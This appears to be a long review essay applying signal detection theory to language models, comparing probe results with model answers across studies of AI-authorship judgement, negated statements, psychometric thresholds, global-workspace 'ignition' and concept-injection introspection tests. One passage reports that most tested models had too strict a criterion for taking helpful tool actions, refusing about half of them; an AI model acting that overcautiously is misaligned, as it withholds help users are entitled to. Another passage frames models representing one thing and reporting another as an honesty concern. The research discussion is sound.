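The last three models can't be distinguished by their choices alone. A stricter criterion for "are" would fix the first completely, would not help the second, and would make the third wrong every time.

Something like this happens early in pretraining. After 512 training steps, about 0.4% of the total, a probe on the largest Pythia model in the study could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choices were at chance. He and colleagues explain that the activations separate the two answers along one direction, but the difference between the weight vectors doesn't yet point that way. However, they count a choice as correct whenever the margin has the correct sign.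 The last three rows of the table would all score 50% by that measure, so the result alone doesn't rule out a simple bias toward one of the two words.

Two further experiments suggest that more than bias is involved. When He and colleagues decoded a smaller Pythia model's activations from early in training with weights from later in training, the model predicted ordinary text much better. For activations from step 256, the loss fell by 1.50 nats (units of natural logarithm). They also trained four very small models, three of which differed only in how fast the readout learned. The faster it learned, the sooner the model's outputs caught up with what a probe could find.

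But borrowed weights didn't help in every case. On subject number at step 512, none of the readouts from other intermediate points in training beat chance, so the activations probably had to change as well. The gap is also largest early in training and closes on several tasks. The study explains how misreading can arise, but gives little reason to expect this particular kind in a finished model.

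### Why a criterion cannot produce sensitivity below chance

Making the criterion stricter or looser adds the same amount to every logit gap, so it doesn't change the order of the cases or the AUC. If cases without the signal reliably get more evidence for "yes" than cases with it, no criterion can be the cause.

Weak evidence can't be responsible either. It pulls the AUC towards 0.5, and a small sample may land below that by luck, but a reliable reversal requires information about the signal or something that goes with it. (One does need the AUC for this argument. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can give a negative d′ just because the evidence is more variable in one kind of case than in the other.)

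*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four models were almost equally silent for different reasons. Students wrote short German chat messages, and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote messages on the same topics. Laubrock asked these two models, along with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether a human or an AI had written each message and how confident they were. With each of five versions of the prompt, every model labelled at most 16% of the AI-written messages as AI. Even the two models that had written messages recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own.

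The models' confidence ratings differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUC between .69 and .90, depending on the prompt. An AUC of .90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, and the model should pick the AI message from a pair 90% of the time. So Opus had good evidence under at least some prompts, but a strict criterion kept it from reporting the AI messages. GPT-5.4-mini had AUCs between .20 and .34, which means it tended to rank the students' messages as more likely to be AI than the actual AI messages. With a more lenient criterion, it would have flagged students' messages first. GPT-5.4's AUCs ranged from .53, which indicates almost no usable evidence, to .73.

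An evaluator who had only the yes-or-no answers would have given all four models nearly the same score.

### Judging whether an AI wrote a text

For his main study, Laubrock used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whose activations he could record. For each, he compared the base model, which has only been pretrained, with the assistant version produced by post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues.

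The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 segments of local newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters, all in German. Laubrock asked whether a human or an AI had written each text. He used the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human) as the evidence behind the answer, and averaged it over both orders of the two options.

Weak evidence can't explain the results. Linear probes separated human from AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the texts themselves contained clear clues.

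In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, which seems to favor a strict criterion as the explanation. But the evidence behind those answers was often nearly useless, and in several cases it was reversed. After post-training, d′ was −1.01 for Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments and −0.81 for Gemma 3 12B on the chats.

The criterion was also fairly easy to move. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and in the rest the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures. d′ changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Between the two figures, an ideal observer would shift the log-odds for every text by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, and five of the six post-trained models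 shifted by more than the full amount. So post-training made most models more responsive to the stated percentage, although on average it made the models worse at telling the texts apart.

That decline was 0.34 in d′ (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56) when both versions of each model were given the same prompt. All six model families declined on average, though two barely did. When two other wordings of the prompt were included, the average decline was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings, so the decline is an average tendency with many exceptions. OLMo 2's d′ on the chats, for example, rose from −0.07 to 0.28.

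A model can rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages partly because the clues differ between kinds of text. A probe that Laubrock trained on the newspaper segments made the same error when he applied it to the chats. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of an AI, which was wrong in these chats because the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students did. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as stiff and formal, but he couldn't test this directly.

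Adding 16 correctly labelled texts to the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. The models could therefore partly correct how they read the clues without any change to their weights. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in every comparison.

### Negated statements, where post-training helped

Laubrock couldn't share his German texts, so he repeated the main analyses on 748 publicly available pairs of true and false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes on the base models identified every true statement in all six families, which gives a d′ of 4.54, the largest the method can return.

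| Model | Answers of the base model (d′) | Answers after post-training (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The Gemma base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability on "True" and "False" together, so their figures are less reliable.)

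The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" almost every time, with a criterion (c) of 3.0 and 2.6, respectively. In Apertus, the evidence for "True" was stronger for false statements than for true ones, so a more lenient criterion would not have made it accurate, even though c alone would suggest that the criterion was the problem.

The likely cause also appears in the truth probes of Poulis and colleagues. In both base models, a probe trained on plain statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if it ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. If the base models' answers relied on the same direction, that would explain why they were wrong, but Laubrock didn't check whether the probe and the answers agree on each statement.

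The contrast with statements that need no negation also supports the misreading explanation. On a set of plain statements about diverse facts, probes were far from perfect, and most base models' answers were already close to the probes' performance. OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of 1.79, against 2.15 for its probe. Post-training changed the answers little. Performance on this set was limited mostly by what the model had encoded, so a better readout could have improved it only a little.

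### Where the misreading arises

Laubrock located the changes with two interventions on OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of post-training. In one, model stitching, he joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another. This works because both copies started from the same weights.

On the textbook summaries, the damage from post-training was in Apertus's early layers. The model had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. Combining the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model with the rest from the fine-tuned one gave a d′ of 0.59, and the reverse combination gave −0.50. If post-training had changed only the last step, the upper layers would have determined how well each combination did. However, the reverse combination did much worse than either original model, so stitching layers together can add effects of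 its own, at least for judgements this close to chance.

In the other intervention, patching, Laubrock ran one of the two copies on a prompt and replaced some of its activations with the other copy's. At layer 16, replacing the activations at the text's tokens made almost no difference. Replacing those at the positions after the text, where the question appears, transferred the whole effect of fine-tuning. With the base model's activations there, the fine-tuned Apertus rose from −0.04 to 0.41.

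The patch shows where the copies differ but not which computation produced the difference, because by layer 16 the later positions already contain information from the text. It therefore doesn't establish that fine-tuning left the representation of the text unchanged and altered only how information from it reaches the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, the activations of the text itself also carried part of the difference.

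In OLMo 2, Laubrock took the fine-tuned model's activations at the tokens of a negated statement and put them into layer 12 of the base model. This transferred 82% of the improvement from fine-tuning, so the base model's later layers could use the truth of a negated statement once they received it in a suitable form. In Apertus, the same patch transferred at most 23% at any layer, while patching the activations after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

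"Misread" therefore covers at least two faults. The signal may be in a form that the later layers can't use, or the later layers may respond to the wrong thing. A probe can't distinguish these faults, since it scored perfectly on both models, before and after fine-tuning.

### Two thousand labelled examples

Laubrock also tested whether training data can set the direction of the readout. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, and in some versions added about 2,000 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a German news text. These judgements were correct in one version and random in another.

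| Test texts | Conversations only (d′) | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels improved the model's judgement from nearly useless to good on three kinds of text, two of which came from different sources than the training texts. It made the judgement worse than chance on the chats, where the clues differ. Another version, trained on the same texts but with an unrelated question, showed no such gains on the newspaper segments or textbook summaries, so practice at answering yes or no doesn't explain the improvement.

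The probes indicate that the model learned to read information it already encoded. Probe results on the text hardly changed with training. Laubrock also applied a probe for AI-written news from the untrained base model to the chats. Its scores correlated at .68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, and at .04 with the answers of those trained on random labels. Classifiers based on words or short strings of letters agreed much less closely with the trained models, so shared surface clues probably don't explain the whole correlation.

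This is the strongest evidence in the study that a silent model may lack only a suitable readout. It doesn't establish why ordinary post-training had made the judgement worse. The 20,000 conversations alone did not reproduce that decline, but they were only about 2% of the original data. When Laubrock searched the full fine-tuning data of OLMo 2, he found 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true and none to judge whether an AI had written a text. This difference fits the opposite effects on the two tasks, but it is only a correlation.

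### Wrong answers with the right value present

The model chose between two answers in all these tasks. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) used a task with about 50 possible answers. Each prompt set one key to a value such as "apple" and, after a few hundred tokens of filler, set a second key to another value such as "banana". More filler followed, and the prompt ended with a question about the first key's value. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was right 20% of the time when each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long.

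Karim and colleagues separated errors in which the model wrote the wrong candidate value from those in which it wrote something other than a candidate. Only the latter could reflect reluctance to answer. When the model wrote the wrong candidate, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. They call such information "present but not used".

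That phrase is somewhat too strong. The logits come directly from the final layer, and the correct value's logit may well have risen, but not enough to be the highest. The models tended to prefer the most recent value, and this bias works much like a criterion. It could keep the correct value from being chosen even if the readout gave the evidence its full weight. It would be useful to check how often the correct value comes second, as Swets, Tanner and Birdsall did with human observers in 1961.

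The 0.739 is also the highest of the probe's four accuracy scores. With 512 tokens of filler, its accuracy fell to 0.390, and on a harder task, with a single key that kept changing value, it was 0.354 and 0.124. Some of the failures at longer distances therefore look more like cases of weak evidence, at least of the kind a linear probe can find. Repeating the correct value every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Repetition supplies fresh evidence, so it would work whether the original evidence was weak or misread.

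### Signals that reach other logits

So far, we have measured the evidence behind an answer by the gap between the logits of the possible answers. A signal missing from this gap may still have reached the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave images to three models that handle both pictures and text, and asked questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They trained probes to recover other facts about the image from the activations or from varying numbers of logits.

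One such fact was how many other objects the image contained, which no question mentioned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, always guessing the same number would be off by about 2.0 objects on average. A probe on the activations was off by 0.60. A probe on only the "yes" and "no" logits was off by 1.78, so those two logits held little of the information. With the top 500 or so logits, the error fell to 0.84.

The two main logits contained only modest information even about image degradation, which did affect the answers. Fedzechkina and colleagues report that probes could predict the amount of visual noise from these logits with high accuracy, but for simple computer-generated scenes the error fell only from 1.00 to about 0.78.

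Nobody had asked these models to count the other objects, so they weren't failing at anything. But the study matters for diagnosing a silent model. If the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores has an AUC of 0.5, the signal may still be present in the scores of words that the model would almost never choose. An evaluator might then conclude that the signal was lost before the output, when the readout had carried it into scores that don't affect this answer.

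### When the criterion is to blame

Laubrock cites Villuri and colleagues (2026), who attribute gaps between probe results and model answers mainly to a miscalibrated decision threshold, called the criterion in signal detection theory. He replies that a miscalibrated threshold can't explain sensitivity below chance. He is right, but many gaps don't involve sensitivity below chance, and the threshold account fits the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in his pilot well.

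The best evidence for strict criteria comes from decisions to act. Dong and colleagues built a test in which a rule calculates how strong the case for acting is. Each question describes an object or place and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. A number v gives the state, with 0 as the goal, and the tool changes it by an amount m. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the state to the goal:

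ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has a v of −2 and a humidifier adds 2, so ΔU is 2 and the right answer is "yes". In a dangerously wet room with a v of 3, the same humidifier gives a ΔU of −2. The model needs the same knowledge of humidifiers for both questions, so if it answers them differently, it must be responding to the state of the room.

Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's answers. The curve's slope measures the model's sensitivity, and the model's criterion is the value of ΔU at which it answers "yes" half the time. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could determine well, 18 had too strict a criterion for acting. The typical model answered "yes" to only about half of the actions that would have helped. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B were on opposite sides of the neutral point, so size alone doesn't determine the criterion.

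They also moved the criterion directly. Steering a Mistral model along a direction taken from its own activations raised its rate of tool calls on another benchmark from 37% to 55% and lowered the criterion, c, from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points. When they trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the criterion shifted without a significant change in sensitivity, as one would expect if criterion and sensitivity depend on at least partly separate processing.

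Neither a strict criterion nor a misread signal explains every silent model, so an evaluator has to measure which applies. This includes models that say "no" by default when asked whether someone has planted a concept in their activations.

### Consequences for the three views of detection

The three views disagree least about a model with a strict criterion. Its activations carry the signal, its later layers use the signal to shift the probabilities, and a rating or a forced choice can reveal it. All three views count this as detection, and the model answers "no" only because it requires more evidence to say "yes".

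On the permissive view, a model with weak evidence still detects the signal to some degree. Defenders of the other two views can agree to the extent that the evidence affects what the model does or can report. They then disagree mainly about how much is enough to count as detection.

The views differ on misread signals. On the permissive view, the Apertus base model detected the truth of every negated statement, since a probe could read it without error. On the use view, the model probably detected whether the city belongs to the country instead. Reliably backwards answers show that a model uses some signal related to the one in question, but not that it detected the right signal and then gave the opposite answer. Similarly, the models that labeled stiff chat messages AI-written had detected stiffness.

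Laubrock describes his models as representing one thing and saying another, and considers this a concern for judging whether language models are honest. This description seems too strong for authorship, because a count of words in the raw text separates the two classes as well as the activations do, so the separation alone doesn't show that the model represents who wrote the text. The description fits the negated statements better, because the model has to combine a fact about the world with the word "not", and the probe found the result of that combination at the last position of the prompt.

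On the report view, whether a model counts as having detected a signal depends on how much help it may have in reporting it. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt leave the model's weights unchanged, so if it then answers well, the signal was arguably available all along, though the examples also indicate which clues to use. Fine-tuning on two thousand examples changes the weights, so success afterwards shows what the model could learn to report, which is much weaker evidence of what it had detected before.

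## Whether a signal registers gradually or all at once

Most of the experiments so far compared inputs that contain a signal with inputs that don't, but signals also vary in strength. A passage can have two extra words about the sea or twenty, and a model that answers "no" at two may answer "yes" at twenty. The point where the answer changes is not necessarily the threshold of detection.

Whether internal sensitivity to a signal counts as detection depends on what happens inside the network as the signal gets stronger. If internal activity rises smoothly, it has no jump at the point where the network's answer changes, and "below threshold" describes only the output. If the activity stays low and then jumps at some layer, that jump is a candidate for the moment of detection. It would also give defenders of the report view a dividing line that depends less on how the evaluator words the question.

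### Curves for observers and for neurons

A psychometric function shows how often an observer answers correctly, or answers "yes", at each strength of a signal. The experimenter runs many trials at each of several strengths and fits an S-shaped curve to the proportions. For choices between two options, *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* gives a common formula:

p = 1 − 0.5 · exp(−(s/α)^β)

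Here s is the strength of the signal, p is the proportion of correct answers and β sets the steepness of the curve. Without a signal, p is 0.5, the proportion expected from guessing. Researchers call α the threshold, and when s equals α, p is about 0.82. That value follows from the formula and isn't evidence that anything changes at that strength.

A neurometric function is the corresponding curve for a neuron. In *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (1992), Britten and colleagues trained monkeys to judge which of two opposite directions a cloud of dots was moving in. The strength of the signal was the share of dots that moved together while the rest moved at random. On the same trials, the researchers recorded from single neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion.

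Britten and colleagues calculated how well an ideal observer could choose the direction of motion using only one neuron's activity, since the neuron itself doesn't choose. The observer compares one response to motion in the neuron's preferred direction with one response to the opposite motion, and picks the larger as the response to the preferred direction. The share of correct picks over all pairs is the AUC, and plotting it against the strength of the signal gives the neurometric function. Researchers can also estimate the AUC by sampling pairs at random. *Shape Invariant Coding of Motion Direction in Somatosensory Cortex*, a study of touch, used 500 draws for each comparison.

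Most of the neurons in the 1992 experiment had thresholds about the same as the monkey's or lower. This is surprising because a monkey has many such neurons and should do better by averaging their signals. The usual explanations are that neighbouring neurons share some of their noise, which averaging can't remove, and that the monkey's decision also draws on less informative neurons.

The close match also depended on the stimulus, because Britten and colleagues adjusted the dots to suit each neuron. In a later study of the same area, *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area*, the stimuli often didn't match a neuron's preferred direction. Single neurons' thresholds averaged about 12 times the monkey's own in one animal and 16 times in another. An evaluator who compares a model's answers with its activations similarly has to choose which direction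 in a layer to measure, because the most sensitive one may have a much lower threshold than a typical one.

### How smooth evidence can look like a threshold

In 1993, Britten and colleagues reported that the firing rates of most MT neurons rise roughly in proportion to the share of dots moving together. The neurometric function still levels off, because the proportion of correct answers can't go above 100%.

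"Yes" answers can follow an S-shaped curve for a similar reason. Suppose that each extra sea word adds half a standard deviation to a model's evidence, and that the model answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion λ, measured from the centre of the noise curve. Then

P("yes") = Φ(0.5s − λ)

where s is the number of extra words.

| Extra sea words | Average evidence | "Yes" if λ = 2 | "Yes" if λ = 1 | Forced choice against a plain passage |
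|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% | 50% | 76% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 84% | 92% |
| 6 | 3 | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| 8 | 4 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The model's evidence rises by the same amount at every step. With the criterion λ at 2, the model seems to have a threshold at four words, and lowering λ to 1 moves the apparent threshold to two words. The forced-choice results are the same for both criteria.

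A steeper curve wouldn't prove there is an internal threshold either. If the noise were a tenth as large and the criterion stayed where it was, the model would almost never say "yes" at three words and would almost always say it at five, even though the evidence would still rise in a straight line. The cut-off could be a simple bias in the logits or, as in some experiments with planted concepts, internal features that make "no" the default answer.

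Averaging over passages can make a sudden internal jump look gradual, because each passage may cause the jump at a different number of words. The evaluator therefore has to look at individual cases at a single strength near the threshold. Gradual evidence would usually form one cluster with many intermediate values, while an all-or-none jump would form two clusters with little between them.

### Contrast thresholds and the wording of the question

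Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured psychometric functions for models that take both images and text. They filtered images of random noise so that each contained only detail of a certain fineness, and varied the contrast over 160 levels from 0 to 0.8. They then asked eight open models whether each image contained a pattern, using 25 wordings of the question and ten images for every combination of wording, contrast and fineness. The threshold was the contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time.

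Sensitivity here means one divided by the threshold. People are most sensitive to detail of intermediate fineness. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human curve ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Rewording the prompt for the same images affected the answers of the two InternVL2.5 models much more than those of LLaVA-1.5.

Earlier studies trained classifiers on a network's activations or measured distances between them. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues object that such methods depend on an arbitrary choice of decoder. They are right, but asking the model makes the result depend on its criterion for answering "yes". A wording that makes the model more likely to answer "yes" lowers its threshold even when it can't distinguish the images any better.

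Their formula for the share of "yes" answers at contrast c makes this harder to notice:

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)

The function used to estimate the thresholds gives exactly 0 at zero contrast, which amounts to assuming that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image. The thresholds therefore can't show whether a new wording changed the models' sensitivity to the pattern or only their criterion for reporting one. The false-alarm rate on the blank images would help separate the two, as would asking the models which of two images contains the pattern.

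### Graded evidence behind a choice between two answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, measured the evidence behind such choices. They asked models which of two patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was round. In each task they varied the strength of the signal so that the choice ranged from ambiguous to easy. A model computes the same logits every time it sees the same image, so the researchers made many images at each strength, varying irrelevant details such as the exact position of the patches. This variation served the same role as noise in a nervous system.

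Qwen 2.5 7B's choices followed an S-shaped curve in all three tasks, while the average gap between the logits of the two answers rose in nearly a straight line, as in the invented table. The model was also biased against answering that the lower circle was larger, and would give that answer on only about 12.5% of trials when the circles were equal.

The straight line is an average, so it could hide jumps at different signal strengths for different images. A further result from Kumaran and colleagues makes this less likely. As the signal got stronger, the size of the logit gap grew on trials where the model was right and shrank on trials where it was wrong. In the contrast task, the slopes were +8.08 and −1.11, respectively.

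On the old threshold view, wrong answers come only from trials on which nothing registered, so the gap on wrong answers shouldn't depend on signal strength. If evidence is graded, the gap should shrink as the signal gets stronger, because evidence that favors the wrong answer despite a strong signal usually favors it only slightly. The decline in the contrast task was small, but the slope for wrong answers was also negative in the other two tasks.

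The study found the same signatures in three other models and in a task that relied on memory. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still helped predict which answers were correct, but the full pattern disappeared. In the simple tasks, the models always chose between two descriptions of a visible image, and deciding whether a faint pattern is there at all could work differently.

### Graded activations that the answer may not depend on

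Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared activations, answers and the effects of interventions for one graded feature, the size of a number. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice is a fixed proportion of the quantity. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 should also barely be able to tell 100 from 120. We would expect this if the mind represents quantities on a logarithmic scale.

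In a preregistered study, Cacioli recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and measured the distance between every pair. At every layer in the later half of both models, the distances followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms more closely than the plain difference. At the layers where the pattern was strongest in Llama, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for plain differences. So the models represent large numbers closer together than small numbers with the same difference between them, but this compression is gradual, with no obvious jump.

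The models' answers didn't closely follow the activations. When Llama had to pick the larger of two numbers, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", its accuracy rose from 75% when one number was 5% larger to 89% when it was three times as large. Its estimated threshold was a difference of about 20%, which is in the human range, but the 95% interval ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral's estimated threshold was 53%, and the plain difference between the numbers predicted its answers better than their ratio did.

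Both models were at chance when comparing durations or distances, although their activations for these also had a logarithmic structure. Cacioli notes that the questions mixed units, such as days and years, so the models may have failed to convert them. Mistral was also at chance on one test with plain digits, which he attributes to a missing readout. But in his intervention experiment, both models were right on more than 97% of digit comparisons, so the wording of the first test seems a more likely cause.

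For the intervention, he shifted the activations along a direction that tracked the size of the number and measured how much the answer's probability changed. The planned version of this test failed because the questions were too easy, so he repeated it with harder ones.

| Model and layer | Effect compared with random directions |
|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 4.1 times |
| Llama, layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest | 1.2 times |
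| Mistral, layer 13 | 2.9 times |
| Mistral, layer 22, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest | 2.3 times |

Cacioli concludes that models use the size of a number in early layers, not in the later layers where the pattern is clearest. The results for Llama fit this conclusion much better than those for Mistral. Even in Llama, the shift at layer 5 changed the probability by only 2.8 percentage points. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many other directions would also have fitted the data equally well. Still, a smooth curve at one layer is weak evidence about what drives the answer, as a jump would be.

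### Ignition

Global workspace theory predicts that a stimulus reaches awareness all at once. According to Dehaene and Naccache, a stimulus too weak to reach awareness activates specialised circuits only briefly. When a stimulus does reach awareness, the activity suddenly amplifies itself about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears, spreads to the prefrontal cortex and many other areas, and persists. They call this ignition. The content of the workspace can vary in intensity, but on their theory it is either in the workspace or not.

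Repeating one stimulus exactly at threshold is a strong test. Sergent and colleagues found in 2021 that brain responses to such a stimulus can form two clusters, as if the brain settles into one of two states on each trial. A fixed cut-off applied only when choosing an answer wouldn't produce two clusters in the brain activity before the choice.

A transformer has no loops within a single pass through its layers, so activity can't amplify itself as it does in the brain. But later layers could amplify what earlier ones compute, which would make depth a rough counterpart of time in the brain.

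### How a model settles an ambiguous word

Anthropic's researchers looked for something like ignition in the study that introduced the J-space, the small part of a model's activations that most affects what it can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they gave a model words that were partly one country and partly another. They did this by mixing the input embeddings of two countries, e_A and e_B, in varying proportions:

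mixed vector = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

They put the mixture into 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", using 16 pairs of countries. As they raised α from 0 to 1, they measured how far each layer's activation had moved along the line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A.

In the early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content, it stayed near one end and then switched abruptly to the other as α changed. This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the switch can't be an artifact of the lens.

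The researchers also examined the most ambiguous mixture for each pair. In early layers, most activations were about midway between the two countries. About halfway through the model, the J-space part had split into two clusters, one for each country, while the rest of the activation still had many intermediate values. In later layers, both parts had split.

This is good evidence that the model turns a graded input into a nearly all-or-none state before it produces any output. It is weaker evidence of ignition, partly because the change builds up over many layers. The range of α over which the activation switches narrowed steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so much of the sharpening came before the J-space's content became meaningful. The two clusters also come from different sentences, because the model processes the same sentence the same way every time. Some sentences tip the mixture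 towards one country and some towards the other, whereas in the brain the same stimulus can produce either outcome.

The third reason matters most for detection. A half-and-half mixture of France and China is ambiguous, but it isn't faint. The experiment tests how the model switches between two strong readings, and a model could do that abruptly while still registering a single weak signal gradually. The mixtures are also unlike anything in training, where every token is a whole word or piece of a word, so the later layers may just move an unfamiliar vector towards the nearest familiar one.

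### The test with a faint image

To deal with the problem of faintness, Dehaene and Naccache proposed showing a multimodal model the same image at many levels of contrast. If the model has something like ignition, activity in the earlier layers should rise steadily with contrast, while the J-space should stay nearly empty up to some contrast and then switch on. At that contrast, repeated trials should form two clusters. If the model always processes an image in the same way, the experimenter would have to add slightly different noise on each trial. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the experiment with mixed countries, which Anthropic added after their first draft, but still regard ignition as not fully demonstrated.

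They also suggested looking for competition, since a workspace with limited room should make it hard to hold two things at once. Anthropic's results were mixed. When the model had to keep two topics in mind while copying a sentence, both appeared in the J-space at the same token about as often as chance would predict. But a topic and the answer to a sum tended to exclude each other. At tokens where one was prominent, the other was also prominent only 9% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. The answer became prominent somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had only the sum to keep in mind.

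Nobody seems to have published the full test with faint images. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built one of the tools for it, a version of the Jacobian lens for models that process images. In one experiment, they checked whether the lens ranked the answer to a question near the top when the evidence came from an image, a sentence, both or neither. Either kind of evidence raised the answer's rank. But the evidence was either present or absent, so the experiment can't show whether the rank rises gradually or jumps as the evidence gets stronger.

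In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) varied signal strength by hiding different shares of the words in a text. He trained probes at every layer of 12 models and measured how steeply their accuracy rose from one layer to the next. A steep rise shows that information becomes easy to decode within a few layers. The activity at each layer could still vary smoothly with signal strength. Rahbar predicted that the rise would be steeper for stronger signals, but it didn't steepen consistently.

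The index is also doubtful. In 23% of cases, the fitted steepness β hit the maximum of 300 that Rahbar allowed. By his formula, a rise takes 4.39/β layers, so the average β of 130 for ordinary transformers corresponds to about 0.03 of a layer. Probes give only one accuracy per layer, so the data can't distinguish between β values this high.

A full test could combine the contrast series of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues with the lens of Huang and Wang. On every trial, the researchers should measure how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. If that measure jumps as contrast rises, they could patch in its value from just below the jump and see whether the model stops reporting the image. If they instead counted a concept as present when it was among the lens's top 25 words, even a smooth rise would look like a sudden switch, because the concept is either on the list or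 not. Describing an activation with a limited number of J-space directions would cause the same problem.

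## Whether a model can report a signal planted in its own activations

In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and asks whether the model notices anything. The text is the same with and without the injection, so the signal exists only inside the network. The experimenter also knows what the signal is, how strong it is, and which layers and token positions received it. This avoids two problems with signals placed in a text or an image, where the experimenter controls the input but has to infer what the network does with it. A probe that seems to find sea words may be responding to awkward phrasing, and the model may base its answer on the text itself.

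The experimenter put the signal at those positions, so no probe is needed to establish that the network encodes it there. On the permissive view, that is enough to count as detecting it. The experiments are relevant to the other two views because they test whether the planted vector affects the model's answer and whether the model can report that it is there.

### The procedure and the first results

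To make a vector for bread, the experimenter records the model's activations on a prompt about bread and subtracts the average for neutral prompts. The experimenter then adds this vector to the model's activations.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced the test in 2025. The model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. When a thought was injected, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models he tested, reported it and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they and Anthropic's other production models never claimed to detect one.

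A success rate of one in five is far from chance when the false-alarm rate is 0. With the usual correction for a rate of 0, it gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a strict criterion.

Answering "yes" is more informative than naming the concept. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that a model with a "bread" direction added to a late layer will naturally tend to say "bread". It may therefore name the concept without detecting anything. But a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the idea that somebody has injected something, so it's less clear why adding one would lead the model to answer "yes".

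### One question with four different documents

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They added the vector to layers 21 to 42, but only while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, a fixed message and a fixed reply. Then they removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

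In this design, the model can't infer the injection from something odd it has written, because the researchers wrote the text. They also remove the vector before the model answers, so the injection can affect the answer only through the stored results of earlier computation.

The researchers used nine concepts, including cats, death and programming, and made ten versions of the vector for each. They also varied a background document in the first message. One explained how a transformer can draw on its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Another was meaningless filler of the same length, and a third was a poetic text about what stands out to a mind. In their post about the study, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues give the average probabilities, from which one can calculate d′ and c.

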